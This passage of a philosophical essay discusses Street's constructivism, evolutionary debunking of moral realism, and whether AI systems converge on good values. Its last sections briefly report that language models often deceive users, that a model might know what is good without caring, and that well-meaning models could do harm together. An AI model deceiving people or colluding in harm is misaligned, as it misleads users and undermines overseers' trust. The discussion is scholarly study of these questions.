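Street uses the example of breaking a bone, which is bad and which evolutionary theory would predict people think is bad. On her view, selection gave people a horror of broken bones along with many other attitudes. The judgement that broken bones are bad withstands scrutiny in light of those other attitudes, since someone with a broken leg can't do much of what she wants to do. Street holds that withstanding this scrutiny is enough to make the judgement true.

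Street leaves it to scientists to find out where our attitudes came from, and can accept any answer they give. If culture turned out to matter far more than natural selection, she would not have to change her view.

"Before life began, nothing was valuable," Street writes. Creatures then began to value things because those that valued certain things tended to survive. But people can still discover that something matters. A father who cares about his daughter's happiness may discover that her music lessons matter, though he had never thought about them.

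Other antirealists can also escape the dilemma. Error theorists, for example, deny that there are moral truths, so they don't have to explain why our beliefs would match them, but they have to give up the claim that slavery is wrong. Street wants to keep such claims and explain what makes them true. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) note that some philosophers even class constructivism as a form of realism, though it isn't one in Street's sense.

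### What follows from a person's values

Street calls her view Humean constructivism, after David Hume, and agrees with him that reasoning alone can't tell anyone what to value. Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Street defined her view in her 2008 paper *Constructivism about Reasons*, as Guardo explains in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*. On this view, a consideration is a reason for someone to act if the judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons.

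Earlier constructivists often had a narrower aim. John Rawls held that the just principles for a society are those that people would choose if they didn't know what position they would have in it. This assumes that people are free and equal, which a slaveholder would deny. According to *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), another of Selim Berker's course handouts, Street calls such theories "restricted" because they explain some truths about value by assuming others. Her own theory is meant to explain all truths about reasons without assuming any.

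Philosophers usually define constructivism by a procedure, such as Rawls's imaginary choice. Street (2010) rejects that definition in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* She thinks a procedure is only a way of working out what follows from the practical standpoint, the standpoint of someone who already values something. A claim is "entailed" from that standpoint if it follows from what the person values, together with the other facts.

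Suppose Ann thinks she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, and knows she can get there only by plane. Street says that Ann can't also think, in full awareness, that she has no reason at all to get on a plane. If Ann said she had none, we would doubt that she really thought she had to get to Rome. Street regards this as part of what it means to value an end, much as being unmarried is part of what it means to be a bachelor. If Ann doesn't know that flying is the only way, her values still give her a reason to get on a plane, because the facts determine which means will work.

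So a person can be wrong about her reasons because she is wrong about the facts or because she fails to see what her own values imply. Street's example is a man who thinks he has a reason to treat outsiders worse. He is mistaken if he would give up this judgement after making all his judgements consistent with each other, even if he never does.

Values can also conflict. In an example from *Applications in Metaethics*, Beth thinks she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chilli, and conclusive reason to live a long, healthy life. She doesn't know that the chilli contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. If each judgement settled what she should do, she would have conclusive reason both to eat the chilli and to leave it. Street's solution is that the deeper value takes priority. Depth depends on how strongly Beth holds a value and how central it is to her other values. Living a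 long, healthy life is presumably the deeper value, so she should leave the chilli.

This works well for Beth, but it makes people's deepest values hard to criticise. If a man's contempt for foreigners is stronger and more central than his belief in fairness, then on Street's theory his fair judgements would be the mistaken ones when the two conflict. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, also objects that the theory leaves too little room for error.

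In a handout, Berker questions whether Street has avoided assuming anything about what people have reason to do. Suppose Ann thinks her friend Bob has conclusive reason to get to Rome. Her judgements commit her to thinking that Bob has a reason to fly, but he may not have one, because Ann could be wrong about Bob. So a claim can follow from someone's judgements without being true. To conclude that Ann herself has a reason to fly, Street has to assume that a person's own judgements have a special authority over her own reasons. This is a natural assumption, but a realist would reject it for people with appalling values.

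### Does being an agent commit anyone to morality?

Constructivists could avoid the dilemma and still have a morality that binds everyone if every possible agent's values had the same basic moral implications. Evolution would then only have had to produce agents, and even the lion-like creatures would be committed to the same morality as we are. Kantian constructivists believe something like this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* calls theirs the most ambitious kind of constructivism because it holds that moral obligations bind all rational beings.

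Christine Korsgaard, who supervised Street's doctorate, gave the best-known argument for this view. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. People can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. While they are reflecting, they can't go ahead without a reason.
2. They find reasons in their practical identities, which are descriptions under which they value themselves, such as "parent" or "doctor".
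3. They need these identities because they are human, in the sense of being creatures that can't act without reasons.
4. So anyone who acts for any reason must value her own humanity.

Korsgaard also needs an argument that a person who values her own humanity must value everyone else's. If both arguments work, a torturer is committed to values that condemn what he does.

Street responds in *Coming to Terms with Contingency* (2012) by asking what "must" means in Korsgaard's conclusion. It might mean that all agents have a reason to value their humanity, whatever else they value. But then Korsgaard has assumed a truth independent of people's attitudes, which constructivists are supposed to do without. Or the "must" might be like the one in "a parent must have a child", which is true by definition but gives nobody a reason to have a child. Similarly, a creature that took nothing to be a reason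 would not be an agent, but it would not be making a mistake.

A Kantian can reply that Street's own theory allows a third reading. Street accepts that someone with an aim has a reason to take the necessary means to it. Some things, such as being alive and having some freedom to act, are necessary for pursuing any aim. So all agents have a reason to want them, whatever else they value. This reason comes from the standpoint of agents, but it is more than a definition.

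The reply makes a good case that all agents could share some reasons, but these reasons are limited. A man who intends to kill himself has a reason to stay alive only until he does it. The shared reasons also concern each agent's own life and freedom. Two shipwrecked sailors fight over a plank that can hold only one of them because each has a reason to want to live. To derive morality from these reasons, the Kantian has to show that it is inconsistent to want freedom for yourself and deny it to others. But a tyrant who wants freedom only because it is his own doesn't seem to contradict himself.

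Street's case for the Humean version depends on the failure of arguments like Korsgaard's, so a better argument could still overturn it. Without such an argument, what a person has reason to do depends on the values she happens to start with.

### The coherent Caligula

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent version of Caligula, the Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty. This Caligula values making others suffer, and his beliefs and values fit together perfectly. He knows how much his victims suffer, and no amount of reflection would change his mind.

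| View | Could he exist? | Would he be making a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | Yes | Yes, whatever he values |
| Kantian constructivism | No | Anyone with his values would be, so he couldn't be fully coherent |
| Humean constructivism | Yes | No |

Street has to say that this man would have good reason to torture people. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin found this unacceptable. He held that realism would be more plausible even if realists couldn't answer Street's evolutionary challenge, because only realism supports our conviction that torture is always wrong.

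*Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a summary of Street's reply to Dworkin on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, reports four points in her defence. First, she doubts that any actual human being meets the conditions. The real Caligula presumably cared about some people and had some false beliefs, so his cruelty may have been a mistake by his own standards. Second, she thinks that if we could imagine the coherent Caligula in full detail, it would seem less strange that he had a reason to torture. He would have to lack nearly everything that makes cruelty troubling to us, and might seem more like an alien than a wicked man. Third, his reasons don't give us any reason to join in, so we can still condemn him. Fourth, we would be entitled to stop him.

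Street also suggests separating what is moral from what someone has reason to do. We could still call Caligula immoral, because that is how we use the word, while admitting that he has no reason to care.

Constructivists have good replies to anyone who fears that they would have to tolerate Caligula. His victims have every reason to resist, and other people have reasons to help them. Realists would be no better at persuading him, since a man who loves torture and doesn't care about moral truth won't stop because someone tells him that torture is wrong.

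But realists want to say that Caligula has got something wrong, and Street's replies don't allow her to say that. Her point about actual human beings also makes their mistakes depend on what else they happen to care about. A sadist who feels some compassion may be making a mistake, while one who feels none may not be. The sadist with some compassion could become coherent by getting rid of it, and Street's test would favour this if his cruelty were deeper than his compassion.

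How much constructivism gives up depends partly on how objective people take morality to be. In *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, Hopster (2017) reviews experiments in which researchers asked participants whether at least one side must be mistaken when two people disagree about a moral issue. In a 2013 study by Wright and colleagues, participants treated the acceptability of robbing a bank to pay for a holiday as objective in this sense in 60 to 85 per cent of cases, compared with 15 per cent for abortion in the first three months of pregnancy. Hopster concludes that ordinary moral thinking treats objectivity as a matter of degree, and that constructivists can account for this at least as well as realists.

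The experiments are evidence against the view that people think every moral question has one right answer. They help Street less in the case of Caligula, because most people would probably judge torture for fun the way they judged the bank robbery. The participants may also have been thinking of disagreements between ordinary people, who share many values, rather than disagreements with somebody whose values are completely different. And even if everyone thought morality was objective, they could all be wrong.

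Constructivists also have to accept that they could have had quite different values without being mistaken. This need not make them care less about the values they have. A mother knows that if she had married someone else, she would have had and loved a different child, but this doesn't give her a reason to love her actual child less.

### Is constructivism true from every standpoint?

A realist might try to use constructivism against itself. Suppose Dworkin judges that he has a reason not to torture, and that he would have it even if his other judgements implied that he didn't. If this judgement withstands scrutiny from his standpoint, constructivism seems to imply that realism is true for Dworkin.

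Street replies that the judgement can't withstand scrutiny. Anyone who can ask what he has reason to do can also ask where his values came from, and will then face the Darwinian Dilemma. She therefore thinks that constructivism follows from every possible standpoint, even though no moral value does.

Guardo argues that this conflicts with Street's view that reasons for belief also depend on what the believer values. He imagines Shannon, who usually believes what the evidence supports but thinks she shouldn't accept a conclusion that would make her severely depressed. Street says that realists who see no relation between evolution and moral truth should conclude that most of their values are probably wrong. That conclusion would severely depress Shannon, so by her own standards she has no reason to draw it. On Street's theory, she can therefore remain a realist without making any mistake.

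Guardo doesn't think this is a serious problem, because actual realists accept ordinary standards of evidence and so have to face the dilemma. But it does mean Street can't claim to refute every possible realist from the realist's own standpoint. He also mentions that constructivists can avoid making their view true only for some people by denying that it is a claim about what anyone has reason to do. It would then be a theory of what reasons are, and it would be true even though Shannon would have no reason to believe it.

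Evolution may also have distorted the judgements that led Street to constructivism. In her 2006 paper, she replies to this worry by imagining an alien that understands what it is to value something but has completely different values from ours. The alien could follow the arguments for constructivism, including the Darwinian Dilemma, and accept them for the same reasons a human would. Street concludes that the arguments don't rely on human values.

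This is a good answer if the arguments use only science and an understanding of what valuing is. But Street also needs to assume that a person's own judgements have authority over her reasons, and this doesn't obviously follow from evolutionary theory or the alien's understanding of value. Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, argues more generally that even if evolution greatly influenced our judgements, this is mostly not evidence about what reasons and values ultimately depend on.

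### What could value attractors add?

Humean constructivists can't prove that a coherent Caligula is impossible, but they might hope that selection makes people like him rare. In a passage Guardo quotes, Street says that similarities in people's reasons depend on "contingent similarities in people's evaluative starting points and circumstances". Our common ancestry gave us many of these similarities. If selection among values has an attractor, selection could produce more such similarities, even among agents with very different histories.

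The surviving agents wouldn't need identical values to agree about some things. Suppose that all but ten of 1,000 value systems die out. If each of the ten implies that people should return favours, every remaining agent has a reason to do so. Hopster proposes that constructivists understand moral objectivity as "standpoint-invariance", meaning that a judgement holds from different agents' standpoints. Selection could increase this invariance by removing the standpoints from which a judgement doesn't hold.

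However, selection acts on behaviour, while constructivists need agreement in values. In Alger and Weibull's model, someone who gives because God commands it does as well as any other giver. If he later decides that God wants something else, he and the others will no longer agree about what to do. Similarly, the group that wants happy people and the group that wants paper clips may behave alike only until they start spending what they have saved.

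An attractor can also preserve disagreement, as Skyrms's mixture of greedy and modest people does. If cruel people do well only while they are rare, selection could keep a few of them in the population indefinitely.

Agents with the same kind of values may still want incompatible things. If all parents put their own children first, they will disagree about whose child should get the last dose of a medicine. Kin selection makes such values common, so more selection wouldn't necessarily bring more agreement about what should happen.

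The values that survive might also be terrible. If locust-like agents took over the universe, they could all agree that they had reason to burn galaxies, and on Street's view they might be right about their own reasons. But her view doesn't require anyone alive now to approve of them. Our reasons depend on our own values, and most of us have values that imply we should try to prevent such a future. A constructivist who expects certain values to survive therefore has no general reason to adopt them.

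Suppose, though, that the result is good, and all but one of a million surviving agents value kindness. The exception's reasons for action still depend on his own values. The others can try to persuade him, reward him for behaving well or lock him up. Fear of punishment may give him a reason to act kindly, but only while the others are strong enough to punish him.

Korsgaard's argument, if it worked, would apply even to a coherent Caligula, because it is about every possible agent. Selection affects only which agents exist. If selection removed every coherent Caligula, the remaining agents might all have reasons to be kind, but this would not mean that any of the Caligulas had been mistaken.

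## Does success under selection make a value right?

If selection removed every coherent Caligula and left a population in which everyone valued kindness, that would not prove kindness right. If lasting made a value right, it would do so for winners we dislike too. Suppose the slowest-decaying code told its holders to enslave weaker neighbours and raise many children in the same belief. Slave labour would feed the children, who would grow up to capture more slaves.

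If a value lasts, someone might conclude that it is right by definition, that its lasting is evidence that it is right, or that its lasting is only a fact about the future.

### Do the two arguments fit together?

The attractor argument and the Darwinian Dilemma share the idea that values spread because of what they lead people to do, whether or not the values are true. If the attractor argument is only a forecast, anyone can accept both.

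The appeal to value attractors and the Darwinian Dilemma conflict when someone uses both to work out what is independently right. Such a person might agree with Street that past selection did not favour true moral beliefs, but claim that future selection will lead us to them. They would need to explain why the future should differ from the past. Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, observes that most of the debate about debunking assumes there has been no selection for true moral beliefs. If the attractor is a guide to independent truth, selection must favour such beliefs, which gives realists an answer to the Dilemma.

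Selection might work differently if future agents deliberately favoured successors who understood morality, a process like one Cofnas considered in the human past. But the moral knowledge would come from whatever gave those agents their insight, and selection would only spread it.

The conflict also disappears if moral truth is not independent in the way non-naturalists think:

| What makes a value right | Why selection might lead to it | If the slavers' code won |
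|---|---|---|
| A non-natural fact | Luck, or because knowing the fact helped people last | The slavers would still be wrong |
| Its contribution to fair, stable cooperation | Groups that cooperate well often last | The slavers would still be wrong, because slavery isn't fair |
| What follows from each agent's own values | Selection affects which agents there are | Slavers might have reason to keep slaves, and slaves would have reason to resist |
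| Its ability to last | By definition | The slavers would be right |

Only the last view turns a forecast directly into a moral conclusion.

### Is being right the same as lasting?

The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer came close to saying that success under selection makes a value right. He thought that conduct becomes less warlike and more cooperative as it evolves, and that it thereby gains "ethical sanction". Moore (1903), in *Principia Ethica*, accused him of being influenced by the "naturalistic fallacy", which is to confuse goodness with some natural property. In the chapter *Naturalistic Ethics*, Moore objects that Spencer argues at length that some conduct is more evolved, and then claims to have proved it better. Darwin's theory doesn't supply the missing step from "more evolved" to "better", because "survival of the fittest" refers only to those fittest to survive.

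Moore noticed that Spencer also had another argument, based on pleasure. More evolved conduct produces more life, and life is pleasant on the whole, so more evolved conduct is better. But this doesn't follow if pleasure is the only good. A thousand lives with one unit of pleasure each contain less pleasure than a hundred lives with 20 units each, so the smaller population would be better even if the larger one was more successful in evolutionary terms.

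Moore's open-question argument implies that "good" doesn't mean "lasting". Someone who knows that the slavers' code will outlast every other code can still sensibly ask whether it is good, whereas someone who knows that a man is a bachelor can't sensibly ask whether he is married. Hume had made the related point that an "is" alone doesn't imply an "ought". "The slavers' code will last" doesn't imply that anyone ought to keep slaves, unless we add that people ought to follow whatever lasts.

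A defender of the definition could reply that people once sensibly asked whether water was H₂O, even though it is. In *Neo Social Darwinism*, Robin Hanson similarly says that the charge of fallacy counts no more against evolutionary ethics than against any other concrete claim about where moral value lies. These replies show that Moore's question doesn't refute the definition, but they give no reason to believe it. A utilitarian can at least point to judgements that seem to support her theory, such as that agony is bad. The judgement that slavery is wrong counts heavily against equating what is right with what lasts. The defender might dismiss this judgement as a product of evolution, but evolution may equally have produced our admiration for survival and success.

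The definition also needs a time at which success is measured. In the decay model without conversion, system B had more holders than system A for over 2,000 years, then A overtook it, and after about 900 generations nobody was left. On this definition, either B was right until A overtook it, or no value system was ever right, because none lasts for ever.

### Is lasting a sign of being right?

Lasting is evidence that a code is right only if right codes are more likely to last than wrong ones. Suppose we give a code a 10 per cent chance of being right, and then learn that it has lasted:

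| How likely right codes are to last, compared with wrong ones | New chance that the code is right |
|---|---|
| Twice as likely | 18% |
| Equally likely | 10% |
| Half as likely | 5% |

The middle row applies if selection ignores moral truth. The bottom row applies if scruples are a handicap. Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI, fears they may be one in competition with locust-like values. Even in the top row, winning would add little support for the slavers' code. Someone who thought it had one chance in a million of being right would raise that to two in a million.

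A commenter on Hanson's post argues that cultures learned both morality and physics by an evolutionary process, but that the truth about morality is as independent of evolution as the truth about physics. Success is a weaker sign of truth in morality, though, because a society built on false morality may survive, while a bridge built on false physics is likely to fall down. Sparta, for example, depended on an enslaved population for some three centuries.

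The comparison works better for naturalists. If slavery is wrong partly because it makes people resentful and rebellious, its wrongness can help bring down a society that practises it, so a code's survival is some evidence in its favour. Non-naturalists can't argue this way, because the moral facts they believe in have no effects.

### Which environment decides?

What survives depends on the conditions. Moore pointed out that if the Earth gradually cooled, a species "which we think infinitely lower" might survive us. He thought evolution towards higher forms was a temporary result of circumstances, and that the same natural laws could produce the reverse.

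Which values selection favours depends on the environment. In the donation game, selection favours giving between siblings but selects against it between strangers who meet once and know nothing about each other. If lasting made a moral code right, selfishness could become right when people moved from a village to a city. Someone who accepts this and says that each environment has its own morality would also have to accept that people can make a value right by changing their environment. By this standard, slavers who burned down every free town would make slavery right, because they would have created a world in which free towns didn't last.

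Selection gives us no reason to treat any one environment, such as the one in which humans evolved, as the proper test. Anyone who chooses the environment with the kindest results is relying on a moral judgement they have already made.

A more promising approach is to look for values that do well almost everywhere. The AI researcher Andrew Critch explores a version of this idea in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*. If two people have to meet in Paris tomorrow but can't communicate, both will probably go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, because each expects the other to. Critch imagines beings from every kind of successful civilisation answering a moral question, such as whether lying is bad, each trying to give the most common answer. They share no history, but they all know that civilisations face pressures to survive and grow. They could naturally agree by asking which answer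 would help civilisations flourish at larger and larger scales.

Critch stresses that calling something "Schelling-good" is not the same as calling it good. A commenter on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* doubts that the imagined beings would agree on a standard, since each might judge by "success at being a civilization like theirs". If answers were weighted by resources, bacteria might count for a great deal, and so might a lone power that had consumed its home planet. Anyone using the method therefore has to decide who counts before it can give an answer.

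Success in many different environments would be somewhat better evidence that a value is right than success in one, because it would probably not be a local accident. But the value might still have succeeded because all those environments rewarded strength.

### What can a forecast tell us to do?

Moore accepted that evolutionary theory could help ethics in one modest way, by showing what people can achieve and how. Hanson's "neo-social Darwinism" is an ambitious version of this idea. The original social Darwinists applied the struggle for existence to politics and reached very different conclusions. O'Connell and Ruse's history *Social Darwinism* discusses the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie, who defended competition in business; the German general Friedrich von Bernhardi, who defended war; and the Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin, who thought species survived through mutual aid.

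Hanson starts with a person who wants to promote something long after her death. To succeed, she has to promote something now that will last and favour her aim later, or that will lead to something else that does. Natural selection is our main account of what lasts, so she can use it to choose what to promote. People like her are the most likely to share her aim in future, so one common strategy is to increase their numbers. She could also make durable objects or sign long-term contracts, but Hanson thinks these have little influence over very long periods.

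He denies that his approach obviously recommends war, racism or genocide. The victims might retaliate, or might have been more useful as allies, and a culture can do well by keeping its principles even when betraying them looks advantageous. But he can't guarantee that his approach will never recommend them.

Hanson compares people who care only about the near future to a drug addict who seeks pleasure now and will probably die within months. The comparison is weak because the addict loses years of his own life, while someone indifferent to the year 3000 loses nothing by it. Another doubt is whether Darwinian theory adds much to ordinary history and economics. The political scientist Bagg thinks some Darwinian account of culture is quite likely true, but denies that this would require social scientists to change their practices substantially.

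The greatest danger is that people will confuse the means with the end. Hanson says selection is only a means in his argument, but he also expects that, for those who use it, evolving well "will seem a lot like an ultimate end". Suppose an abolitionist wants freedom to last, and learns that the slavers' code is spreading. She has a reason to make slavery unprofitable, find allies and help people who escape raise families, but not to become a slaver, because that would do nothing to help freedom last. A slaver could use Hanson's advice just as well, so the advice doesn't show whose aim is better.

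### Convergence without selection

Minds can also come to agree without some outcompeting others. Imagine three towns that give up bear-baiting. In the first, this happens through selection, because bears keep killing the enthusiasts. In the second, all the children learn the same idea of cruelty from the same books. In the third, people notice that they already condemn cruelty to dogs and can't think of a relevant difference between dogs and bears.

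Suppose three towns adopt the same rule against bear-baiting, one through selection, one through learning from books and one through reflection. What their agreement shows depends on how they reached it. Selection shows only that opponents of bear-baiting were more likely to survive. Learning is good evidence for the rule if the books are reliable, but people who read the same books can also share the same mistakes. Reflection at least subjects the rule to criticism, though Street's objection still applies, because people have to criticise their values using other values they hold.

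Some AI researchers claim that almost any system able to acquire values will do something like moral philosophy. A learning system picks up values that suit the situations it meets in training. Sooner or later it meets a situation they don't cover, so it looks for a new value that does, and checks it against the old ones. A person who believes in being kind and not stealing might wonder which charity to support, and consider utilitarianism. If utilitarianism implies that she should rob her neighbour for the greater good, she can modify it, limit it to choices between charities, or reject it.

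Critics reply that AI systems might be uncertain about facts without being uncertain about their values. They would apply their old values to new situations, however badly, without noticing a problem. On this view, humans had to evolve special instincts about norms before they could reason about them.

But even if the method for revising values is universal, different minds could use it and end up with different values, just as two people can do long division correctly and get different answers because they started with different numbers. Defenders of the claim that the method is universal admit that a machine devoted to paper clips might use it to decide what the ideal paper clip is, and never come to care about people. Street's lion-like creatures could also be excellent philosophers and still not share our values.

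### Is there a "natural abstraction" of good?

In *Dialogue* (2026), davidad and Gabriel Alfour debate whether AI systems are already converging on what is good. Alfour runs projects that aim to slow AI development, and davidad directs an AI safety programme at the British research agency ARIA. In davidad's view, good is a natural abstraction, meaning a concept that many kinds of mind would arrive at independently because it captures a real pattern, as "tree" perhaps does. He also believes that language models came to understand this concept at some point between OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

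This is close to a view he held until about 2012, when he expected any mind that was superhuman in every field to be superhuman at morality too. He later took AlphaZero, a program that became brilliant at board games by playing against itself, as strong evidence that strategic skill could develop without morality. He still thinks it can, but he now believes that the most efficient way to make a system capable is to have it learn nearly all human concepts and make them more coherent, which also greatly helps it become morally good.

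In a second conversation, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, Vals and davidad discuss this in terms of attractors. Here the attractor is a state that an AI's values approach as it reflects and improves itself, rather than a state of a population. In davidad's view, current models are probably already in the right basin of attraction, though they still have flaws. He thinks they got there by learning from human writing, and that a system trained only by reward would almost certainly miss the basin. He also allows that a model can understand what is good without reliably acting on it, much as a student who understands calculus can still make mistakes in an exam.

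Alfour points out that models often deceive their users and give contradictory moral answers depending on how the question is phrased. If good were a natural concept, like the integral in mathematics, he would expect it to have an agreed definition and whole classes of solved problems, but people still disagree about abortion, prisons and euthanasia. davidad replies that mathematicians could calculate the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral. He predicts that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas will have cleared up by 2032, a useful prediction because it can be tested.

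Much of davidad's evidence comes from long conversations with the models. He thinks that some people with over 1,000 hours of experience can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours. Alfour objects that spending so many hours with models also changes the person, as spending them on a single internet forum would. davidad grants that talking to models restored his own confidence, and that this should make some people very suspicious.

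He also cites research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in many others. This suggests that models have a general concept of good behaviour. But they could have learned that concept from what people call good in their writing, whether or not it matches any independent moral truth.

Commenters on the first dialogue add that a model could know what is good without caring about it, and that several well-meaning models could do harm together. One commenter reports that early versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek gave more moralistic answers about drug use when people asked in Russian. If that is typical, such models may have learned several local moralities rather than a single natural one.

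To explain what would make his attractor good, davidad proposes that minds in other possible universes choose which worlds to simulate, and that the ways of life they choose more often become, in a sense, more real. He thinks the largest coalition of such minds would settle on a common policy without communicating, and that the ways of life it favours are the ethical ones. He expects the coalition to value diversity and mutual benefit, because minds in one universe cannot use force against those in another.

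This is selection on the largest imaginable scale, and Moore's question is still open. If the largest coalition enjoyed simulating slavery, we could still ask whether slavery was good. The lack of armies protects the coalition's members from each other, but it doesn't protect the beings inside their simulations. One commenter calls the theory a "promissory note" and asks whether what the coalition wants is compatible with human flourishing in the near term.

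### Which human values should AI systems have?

If AI systems won't find the right values on their own, people have to choose values for them. Dale and Saad argue that evolutionary debunking arguments affect this choice even if they are unsound, because they can change how confident people should be in their values.

Many proposals aim to make AI follow human preferences. Dale and Saad doubt that this is the right target, since some people are sadists and humanity has a poor moral record. Developers could instead have AI follow the result of a fair procedure, such as a vote, or a particular moral standard, such as benefiting all sentient beings. They could also tell it to follow whatever moral theory is true.

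None of these choices avoids the problem. If evolution discredits our bias towards our own species, for instance, a vote that ignores animals may not be fair. If it discredits all our values, we can't even justify telling an AI to follow the true theory, because that is a value judgement too.

Constructivism only partly protects moral beliefs from evolutionary challenges. Suppose someone thinks wasting food is always wrong, but would give up this belief if she reflected on it with full knowledge of its evolutionary origins. On a simple constructivist view, evidence about those origins is then evidence against her belief.

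An AI system that first encountered debunking arguments after its release might abandon values that had seemed secure in training. Hiding the arguments probably wouldn't work, because a capable AI could rediscover them, or could notice the gap and infer that its makers feared the arguments would succeed. But an AI that accepted every such argument would be dangerous. After learning to reject contempt for animals as tribalism, it might go on to reject the importance of friends and family.

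Dale and Saad conclude that it is safer for an AI to change its values too little than too much, provided that people can correct it. They reason that a safe AI could become dangerous by responding badly to a debunking argument, while a good response won't make a dangerous AI safe.

One proposal is a parliament of AIs with different outlooks. The members can act only through their votes, and the parliament does nothing without a high level of agreement. The hope is that an argument that misleads one member will fail to persuade another. In a suggested test, three copies of GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral duties and a defender of common sense. Researchers show them fabricated evidence that our belief that early death is bad evolved for reasons unconnected with moral truth. The members then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, without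 knowing that the person is imaginary. If the killing requires a unanimous vote, the parliament passes the test as long as one member votes against it.

If each member wrongly voted to kill 10 per cent of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would do so once in 1,000 votes. But copies of one model are likely to share weaknesses. If some arguments fooled all of them, and these came up in 5 per cent of votes, adding copies could not reduce the failure rate below 5 per cent. Dale and Saad suggest using different designs and training data, making members vote independently, and perhaps giving humans a veto.

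Dale and Saad acknowledge that the proposal is much less attractive where delay is dangerous, as in motorway driving. It also protects whatever values it starts with, including bad ones. In 1780, a parliament that required unanimity would have kept slavery for as long as one member supported it. Dale and Saad would allow overseers to update the members, which could fix this, but the overseers would rely on values that evolution had also shaped.
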